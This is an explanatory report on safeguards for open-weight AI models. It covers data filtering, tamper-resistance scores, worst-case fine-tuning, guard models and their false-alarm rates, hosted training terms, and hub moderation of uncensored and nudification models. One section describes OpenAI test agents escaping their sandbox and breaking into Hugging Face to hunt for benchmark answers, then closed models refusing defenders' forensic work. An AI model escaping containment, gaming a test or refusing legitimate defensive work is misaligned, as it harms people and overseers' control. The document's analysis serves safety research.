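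O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in a final phase with more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there.

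A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. To reduce this problem, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, but they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

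The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the biology text that the filter was meant to remove. The models withstood this training for up to 10,000 updates, more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. This durability also helps ordinary users, since a hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model won't bring the knowledge back by accident.

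Even an attack of 10,000 updates costs little. One took about 17 hours on two H200 cards, or roughly $170 at the price Hugging Face gave for its reinforcement learning recipe. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should take more expertise to collect. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or of what quality.

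The filter fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model which needs a search tool to find this information probably gives an attacker limited help, because people could use the search tool themselves. This argument is weaker for an agent that searches the web and combines many documents, which saves its user the work of finding and understanding them.

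The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, using versions of the documents that Claude had rewritten with errors. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training text. It works less well for general tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to comply, which a model can learn from almost any part of it. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Hacking is also a hard case because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking also came from reinforcement learning after pre-training, so filtering the pre-training text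 would not have prevented that training.

The filter might remove knowledge that a hospital needs. O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary biology knowledge with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. Their results therefore can't show whether a filtered model would still be good enough for an infectious diseases ward.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found no clear benefit from the data filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would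 predict. This doesn't necessarily conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' findings, because halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from, while the strict version of their filter discarded every document with two listed terms.

### Scoring resistance over a whole run

Most studies report a model's safety before and after an attack. A safeguard that fails after 50 updates can then get the same score as one that lasts for 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure safety and capability every 100 updates during a 500-update attack. Their safety score S is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and their capability score C is its average on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and take the area under the curve, which they call the tamper resistance integral:

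TRI = (1/T) ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

The published formula omits the division by the length of the run, T, but the published scores imply it.

Suppose two models both start with S at 0.7 and end with S at 0.3, while C stays at 0.6. The first model's safety holds for 400 updates and falls by the 500th. Its S × C is 0.42 at the first five measurements and 0.18 at the last, which gives a TRI of 0.40. The second model's safety falls by the 100th update, which gives a TRI of 0.20. A before-and-after test would rate them equal. Multiplying the scores also penalises a defence that severely reduces the model's capability. A model that guesses on every four-option question gets S = 0.75 and C = 0.25, for a TRI of only 0.19.

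Among the 11 models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, TAR came last with 0.145, below the guessing model in this example. Its safety averaged 0.917 over the run and its capability 0.144. A safety score that far above 0.75 suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues also found heavy damage to the TAR model's capability. It scored about 18% on their general knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format accounted for 8 points of the difference, and wrong answers for the rest.

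The top of the TamperTest ranking is harder to interpret. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model came first with 0.358, despite having no special defence. The best of the defended Llama models scored 0.321 and an undefended one 0.316, a difference too small to mean much when each test has only 100 questions. A model's safety score is also higher if it never learned much biology. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's synthetic training text may have had an effect similar to filtering.

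TamperBench shows how quickly assessments of defences can change. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues described a method called Triplet as "a leading alignment-stage defense", and a workshop version of the paper called it often the most robust and the best at preserving capability. The version published in August drops this praise from its abstract and concludes that current defences largely fail. It includes a defence called CRL, which is apparently Triplet under another name. CRL trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text differs greatly from its activity on harmless text.

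CRL helps when fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL version of Llama 3 had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, and it lost almost no general knowledge. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85. Triplet could therefore outperform the other defences without protecting against a deliberate attack.

Some defences do better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited an attacker to 64 updates, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, and tuned each defence's settings against that attack. A defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of the defences in this experiment scored at least 0.82. Booster might therefore suit a company that fine-tunes models for customers and can limit what those customers do, but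 it would not stop someone who has the weights.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who host a model themselves may not need to change its weights to bypass its safeguards.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also test how dangerous a model would be if someone removed its safeguards. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its stated reason in the model card was that malicious users could fine-tune an open model to make it more harmful, so testing only the released version would miss part of the risk.

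Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these models.

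The researchers tested whether the altered models reached the level that OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. They compared these models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. They also tested open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to see how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download.

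In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran four more tests, and the two models performed about equally on average. The altered model was generally the most capable open model in biology, and it led DeepSeek's R1 by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. But on most of OpenAI's tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

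Extra training on 264 practice challenges improved gpt-oss's hacking only slightly, and it still performed worse than o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or misusing tools, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, and their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

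Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the malicious training, so they probably underestimated the other open models, which strengthens their finding that gpt-oss added little. Their finding that it stayed below High is less secure, because they had small datasets and simple tools and didn't try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. A better-equipped attacker might get more out of it.

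OpenAI's 264 challenges barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but the following year Z.ai's much larger collection of simulated workplaces made GLM-5.3 far better at it than GLM-5.2. A worst-case test can therefore only measure the worst that the tester knows how to produce at the time, and people with later methods can still use the published weights.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a further drawback of comparing a release with existing open models. If every developer adds only a little to what is already available, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out. They therefore recommend judging the absolute level of risk too.

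Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. A month before the gpt-oss release, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested for dangerous capabilities after removing safeguards. Casper and colleagues later examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released up to October 2025, along with several image and video generators, and found such a test only for gpt-oss. Some developers may test without publishing the results. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it removed GLM-5.3's refusals, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which had already released the model's weights.

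### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, ten of which concern training data, training methods that help models resist modification, and testing. They assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make undoing it laborious. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands of fine-tuning updates or more, but when other researchers attack the same models, the best defences last several hundred.

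Some researchers ask whether data filtering can work in many languages and in much larger models, which may learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses. They also ask whether a model can infer dangerous facts from harmless ones, in which case even a perfect filter would not keep out all dangerous knowledge. Several of these researchers, including Casper and O'Brien, worked on *Deep Ignorance* and still regard the evidence on filtering as mixed.

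Some researchers suggest that resistant training should include a wider range of simulated attacks, or start during pre-training instead of afterwards. They accept that post-training may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge. Nobody has a durable way to stop a model from using dangerous information it finds through a search tool. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models, like people, are worse at searching for information on subjects they don't know.

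The results of safeguard tests depend heavily on the attacker's settings and data, and no existing set of tests covers every way of altering a model. Testing the thousands of derivatives that people upload would also take a great deal of computing time.

Casper and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to work on safeguards that withstand modification, since these are expensive to develop and give only partial protection. The researchers don't know whether such safeguards can ever become a meaningful barrier to misuse.

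## Filters, guard models and hosted training services

Even if nobody can make a model's refusals permanent, a hospital can protect its users by downloading a guard model to check the main model's inputs and outputs. Developers make guard models with the same tools that spread new skills. They fine-tune a small open-weight model on labelled examples and upload the result to a hub. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this.

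### How Alibaba built a guard model

Alibaba's team first wrote a policy that defines what Qwen3Guard should flag. The policy lists eight kinds of harmful content, including violence, self-harm and the exposure of personal data, and a ninth category for jailbreaks that applies only to prompts. A hospital that downloads Qwen3Guard also adopts Alibaba's definitions, including a category that covers false information about government actions and historical events.

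The team then collected 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers, many of them written by language models. To stop the guard from treating ordinary words as signs of danger, the team paired harmful questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Harmful answers were harder to obtain because models with safety training rarely write them, so the team generated them with pretrained models instead.

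Several Qwen models voted on the label for each example. Their votes had an F1 score above 0.9 when compared with a small set that people had labelled. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of harmful items that the labeller catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some examples are not clearly safe or unsafe, so Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial". To find these cases, the team trained a strict guard and a lenient one on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the new label wherever their labels differed. The deployer decides whether to block controversial content. A hospital might allow it for doctors but block it in a chatbot for patients.

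Alibaba trained the guard by ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 chat models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the same method that the Erlangen department used for its letters. The guard outputs a label and a category. Alibaba published all three sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence.

The hospital runs the guard before and after its summarising model. The guard first labels the user's prompt, and the hospital's software returns a refusal if the label is "unsafe". Otherwise the summarising model writes its answer, and the guard checks the prompt and answer together before the user sees the answer. This second check can catch a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent, but it delays the reply because the standard guard needs the complete answer. Alibaba therefore made a streaming version that labels each token as the summarising model produces it, so the software can stop an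 answer partway through, though this version is slightly less accurate.

### Four guard models compared

Meta, Google and OpenAI publish guard models too. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark from August, tested Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, among other guards. Llama Guard 4 can check images as well as text, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026).

The first three come with built-in categories, but gpt-oss-safeguard works from a policy that the deployer writes and supplies with each request. A hospital could permit questions about lethal doses and prohibit questions about growing pathogens, then change the rules without retraining the model. The model also writes out its reasoning, so staff can check why it flagged something. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model where developers have too few examples to train a classifier and can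 tolerate a slower response. TechInformed reports that the 20-billion-parameter version fits on a 16 GB graphics card. It also reports that OpenAI concedes classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

The most thorough independent comparison comes from Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*. None of the three sells filters. They tested 24 filters on 1,100 clearly harmful prompts and 300 clearly harmless ones, and most of those filters on harmful answers as well. The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard and the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma:

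| Guard model | Released | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4, 8 | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20, 120 | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 2, 9, 27 | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% |

Qwen3Guard's score comes from its strict setting, which counts "controversial" prompts as harmful. If the deployer lets controversial prompts through, the guard catches 82.3% of harmful prompts. Its smallest version caught 92.7% in the strict setting and takes up only 1.2 GB at two bytes per weight, so a hospital could probably run it on the same GPU as its summarising model.

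With either its strict or its loose setting fixed, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter guard averages an F1 of about 86 on seven sets of English prompts, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard. Alibaba reports an average of 90.0, ahead of every rival, but that figure uses whichever setting did better on each set, and a deployer has to choose one.

Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline cases, which made their prompts easier than many real ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on public prompts and on 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as research or business. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and no guard got much more than half of the new prompts right.

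Young suspects that the guards had seen the public prompts in training. That may explain part of the drop, but the professional framing probably matters more. At most about 40% of Waibl and colleagues' harmful prompts came from existing collections. Even if Qwen3Guard had memorised all of those, it must have caught more than 90% of the rest to reach its overall score. The guard therefore seems good at recognising new requests that are openly harmful, but it often misses those with a plausible cover story.

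Estimates for gpt-oss-safeguard vary even more. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* found that it and Llama Guard caught as little as 25% of unsafe content, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard caught 84%. The estimates probably vary partly because OpenAI supplies no default policy, so testers have to write their own, as *AprielGuard* (2025) did. Wording can make a large difference. When Waibl and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, as a filter, it was 93.9% accurate with a one-line instruction and 86.1% accurate with a longer one.

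General-purpose models can detect harmful prompts about as well as the best guard models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones, but took 0.72 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.19 for Qwen3Guard. General models did better on jailbreaks than specialised detectors, which often reacted to the unusual wording instead of the request inside it. The typical specialised detector flagged about half of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 14% for the typical general model.

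Most guard models are fine-tuned chat models, so unlike simpler filters, they can also answer a harmful request instead of labelling it. Two of the ten that Young tested sometimes did this.

People who build and test safeguards also use models that don't refuse requests. Waibl and colleagues needed realistic harmful prompts and answers, so they generated many of them with an "uncensored" derivative of a Mistral model. In their first run, a small Mistral model used as a filter scored a suspiciously high 97%, apparently because it recognised the style of a related model. They then trained a LoRA adapter on another uncensored model to reword the prompts, and the score fell to 94%.

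It is hard to tell how widely deployers use guard models. Artificial Analysis calls them an essential safety layer across AI products but notes that no common standard exists for evaluating them. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b, but that is the general-purpose model, and few of the people who download it may use it as a filter. Older filters did spread widely through the hub, where the most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images.

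### Why most alarms can be false

A guard with good test scores can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm, because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a company receives one million prompts, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its guard catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
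| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, if p is the share of prompts that are harmful, d the share of those that the guard catches, and f the share of harmless prompts it flags, then

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching more harmful prompts would barely raise the share of flags that are right, which would be about 9% even if the guard caught every one. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 47%. In a hospital, where perhaps one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of the original guard's flags would be right.

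The consequences depend on what the company does with a flag. If it blocks the prompt, 1% of harmless requests fail, which many users would tolerate. If it closes an account after a single flag, more than 90% of the closed accounts could belong to innocent people. If staff spend one minute on each flag, the review takes about 180 hours. Running the guard is cheap by comparison. At Waibl and colleagues' prices, checking a million prompts with Qwen3Guard would cost $129 one at a time, or about $4 in large batches.

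The zeros in the comparison table come from a test with only 300 harmless prompts, too few to measure a rare error. Waibl and colleagues calculate that a guard with no false alarms in that test could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. For half the flags in the example to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.09%. To be reasonably sure the rate is that low, a tester would need roughly 3,300 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

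A second check can remove many of the false alarms. The company could run a fast guard on everything and send only the flagged prompts to a slower model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, or to a person. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, 810 harmful prompts and about 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so 89% of the final flags are correct. The second check also lets through 90 harmful prompts that the first one caught. Real guards tend to misjudge some of the same prompts, so a second guard would remove fewer false alarms than this.

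Filters and guard models work only if the deployer chooses to use them. A hospital that installs Qwen3Guard can protect patients from dangerous advice and stop some misuse by people with a login. However accurate the guard is, someone who runs GLM-5.3 to attack a company can leave it out.

### Fine-tuning on someone else's servers

A hosted training service fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, which gives the provider some control that is missing when people train at home. The provider can screen the training data, test the finished model and close a customer's account. Customers can evade this screening, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies that weakened models through such services.

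As long as a fine-tuned model stays on the training provider's servers, the provider can keep filtering its answers and can withdraw it after a complaint. If the customer is allowed to download the weights, the provider's last chance to prevent misuse is the test before the download.

Thinking Machines, the company behind *LoRA Without Regret*, runs a service called Tinker. Customers control the training with short Python commands and the company manages the computers, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Tinker can fine-tune models as large as Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model. CRMA AI, a much smaller service, takes a customer's data and returns an adapter. The published terms of the two companies give customers different rights over different models:

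| Service | Models | May customers fine-tune them? | May customers download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' free research service | The company's proprietary models | No | No |
| Tinker | The company's own models | Yes, where offered | Only if the company agrees in writing |
| Tinker | Open-weight models that the company specifies | Yes | Yes, including the customer's changes |
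| CRMA AI | Open-weight models | Yes | Yes, as an adapter |

The first row comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service*, and the two Tinker rows come from its *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026. The Tinker terms give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' data and use, by software or by hand. This allows it to screen training data and test models but doesn't commit it to either. The terms also let it suspend an account immediately for a breach of its rules.

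A customer who leaves Tinker on good terms normally has 30 days to download stored weights. The company makes no such promise to customers whose accounts it closes for a breach. Closing an account may therefore prevent a customer from downloading a model, but it does not affect copies the customer has already downloaded.

CRMA AI does not host customers' models for regular use, so its *Terms of Service & API Usage Policy* leaves customers responsible for running the finished adapter. The company therefore can't monitor what people do with an adapter after they download it.

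Contracts can cover downloaded weights too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in July 2026, applies to weights the company makes available and to modified versions of them. It prohibits a long list of uses and attempts to disable built-in protections to carry them out. But the company has no technical means of enforcing these rules on somebody else's computer.

Tinker's standard terms prohibit customers from uploading legally protected information, including health information, so the hospital could not upload real clinical letters. It might be able to negotiate a separate enterprise agreement, which would take precedence over those terms. Otherwise it would have to use data without patient details or train on its own machine, where no provider checks anything.

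The provider's checks matter most for large models. Someone Tinker rejects can still fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on a gaming card with free libraries. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up 470 GB at two bytes per weight, so a strict service can delay someone without a server, but only until they find a more permissive provider or rent several data-centre cards.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

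Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder people defending against an attack, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the AI agent that broke into its systems in July 2026.

The agent belonged to OpenAI, which was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests, according to a company statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The models were not supposed to have access to the wider internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages, and looked for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The attack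 lasted from 9 to 13 July.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems. Safetensors would not have prevented this, because the attack came through the software that processes datasets. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered public models.

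An AI monitoring system detected the intrusion. Staff then wanted to use language models to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused much of this work, Forlini reports. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, which they hosted themselves, and reconstructed the attack in hours. They say this would usually take days. Self-hosting also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

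Fable's refusals followed from its design. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* explains that Fable 5 is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, except that it does not respond to prompts about security. A filter that only examines text cannot reliably distinguish an investigator from an attacker when both submit the same code. A provider can distinguish them by checking who they are, but must do so before the emergency.

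The incident shows that a false alarm can do much more harm than annoying a user. Hugging Face lost help with urgent work, and the refusals did nothing to restrain the agent it was investigating. A month earlier, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter urging the US government to reverse its decision to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter was about who could use the models at all, so it supports a broader point about defenders' access but is little evidence of how often models refuse their requests.

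Some commentators drew stronger conclusions. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng called the case a clear example of open models making defence easier. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. His company depends on open models, but its disclosure is more cautious, describing the case as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

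The caution is justified. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the attacking models' refusals, so the case can't show whether an ordinary customer could have used GPT-5.6 Sol for the same attack. It also can't show how many attacks such refusals prevent, which would have to be compared with the harm they cause to defenders. The disclosure doesn't estimate how much time Hugging Face lost. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would handle attack code, and that makes it useful to attackers too.

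Few victims of an attack could copy Hugging Face's solution at short notice. The company advises other organisations to choose a capable model and set it up on their own hardware in advance. Even a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2 would fill five 80 GB GPUs, based on the size given in SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), and processing the logs would take more memory. A hospital would probably have to prepare a smaller model or arrange verified access to a hosted one.

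## What hubs and developers can still control after release

Once a model's weights are public, Hugging Face can still influence who finds the model on its site and who can download it there. The original developer can choose when to publish the weights and on what terms, but neither can delete copies from other people's computers.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it changes | Effect on copies already downloaded |
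|---|---|---|---|
| Content policy | The hub | What people may upload | None |
| Removal | The hub or the uploader | Whether others can download from that page | None |
| Access conditions | Mainly the uploader | Who can download, and whether the uploader knows who they are | None, though the uploader can warn the people who have one |
| Tags and search ranking | The uploader and the hub | How easily people find the model | None |
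| Licence | The original developer | Which uses are allowed | Still applies, but the developer rarely sees a breach |
| Staged release | The original developer | When the public can first download | None |

### Unrestricted models and models designed for attacks

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". It also prohibits content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. If content breaches the policy, Hugging Face can remove it or suspend the account.

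The word "designed" makes the first rule depend on a model's purpose. A model without refusals will help with a break-in if someone asks, but it will also help a novelist with a poisoning scene or an analyst trying to understand a virus. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told the news site Transformer that the process turns a model into "an answering machine" and does nothing else. On that reading, Hugging Face allows an unrestricted model unless its maker presents it as a tool for causing harm.

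Hugging Face has not enforced this line consistently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their refusals removed. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offers another GLM-5.3 version without that phrase in its name, and claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A third version, from a different uploader, also stayed online, although according to its description it was built for offensive hacking and has produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

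The second of these models falls into the policy's gap. The third seems to break both rules, so either nobody at Hugging Face had looked at it or the company applied its rules unevenly.

Better enforcement wouldn't fix a test of purpose that relies mainly on a model's name and description, because an uploader can comply by rewriting them without changing what the model can do. GitHub faces the same difficulty with tools for making sexual deepfakes or terrorist propaganda. Its *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy covers how a project is configured as well as how its makers market it. For a fine-tuned model, the nearest equivalent to configuration would be the training data. A collection of working exploits in the data is better evidence of purpose than a name, but few uploaders publish their data.

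### How many models have lost their refusals

The figure of 6,500 depends on which tags uploaders chose, and broader searches find more. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the research company 10a Labs (2026), searched Hugging Face for 55 terms and went through the accounts of known producers. It found 12,360 relevant repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original models whose makers had removed the refusals, 8,164 were compressed copies of such models, and the rest were merges and datasets. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and counted 11,598 language models without refusals among more than 700,000 on the hub.

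These totals are rough because 10a Labs had GPT-5 sort the search results and did not check a sample by hand. The trend is clearer, since the same method produced every month's figures. Until late 2025, people who wanted to remove refusals needed to understand how a model works internally. Then a free tool reduced the job to one command. Producers published about 89 new altered models a month before the tool's release and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

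### Where removed models go

Removing the original upload of an altered model does little if other people have already republished it. In 10a Labs' data, people had repackaged each altered model an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats for home computers. Most people who repackage models don't remove refusals themselves. Refusal removal is spread across many accounts. At least 1,055 had produced an altered model, and 61% of them had published only one.

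Repackaging is far more concentrated, so it is a better place for the hub to intervene. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, although 10a Labs reports that versions of them persist elsewhere. The other two made 40% of the total. Closing both would also affect people who use models outside the study, because one of the accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 appear in the study. Deleting only those 364 would be fairer to people who use the rest, but the effect might not last, since much of this conversion work is automated and someone else could take it over.

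Hubs have different rules for image generators, and they host very different numbers of generators whose makers advertise them for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs for such models and found 10,678 on Civitai, 621 on Hugging Face and 20 on Alibaba's ModelScope. All seven hubs with a published policy restrict deepfakes of real people, but their rules on sexual images differ. ModelScope restricts sexual images generally, Civitai restricts only explicit ones, and Hugging Face focuses on minors and consent.

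Those counts are a poor guide to which policy works best. Civitai specialises in image generation, so it has far more image models. The team also counted each version of a model separately. Generators of copyrighted characters make up 38% of the total, and they do much less harm than models that make sexual deepfakes of real people. A keyword search also finds only models whose makers describe them openly.

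The eighth hub is an archive site that publishes no content policy. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day the archive added the largest batch of harmful models in the study, all from Civitai. The archive exists to copy models from other hubs, so its users may have rushed to save these models without the original makers moving, though Wang and colleagues describe the event as a migration. New uploads of harmful models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Civitai had removed 997 models that were still available through the archive in May 2026.

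Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had an empty model card or none. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to report a file when nothing on its page explains what it does.

Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share hashes of the models they remove. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a second hub could recognise an exact copy re-uploaded under another name. The method would miss a compressed or slightly altered version, because any change to the file produces a different hash. Many models circulate in several repackaged versions, and the shared list would need an entry for each one.

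### Nudification tools on Hugging Face

In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

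A year later the problem had shrunk but not gone away. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, describes one user who offered more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of well-known people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. The adapters' file names showed that they were meant for a model used mainly to generate pornography, and none had an age check.

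Transformer also returned to the accounts it had reported on in 2025. Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content, including a model that sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Most of the accounts still existed, so someone whose adapter the company deleted could often upload another. Tools that targeted other celebrities also remained available, and the company had acted mainly on what journalists had pointed out.

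Hugging Face has much more control over its Spaces, small web applications that run on its own cloud service. A visitor to a Space can edit a photograph without downloading a model. In 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

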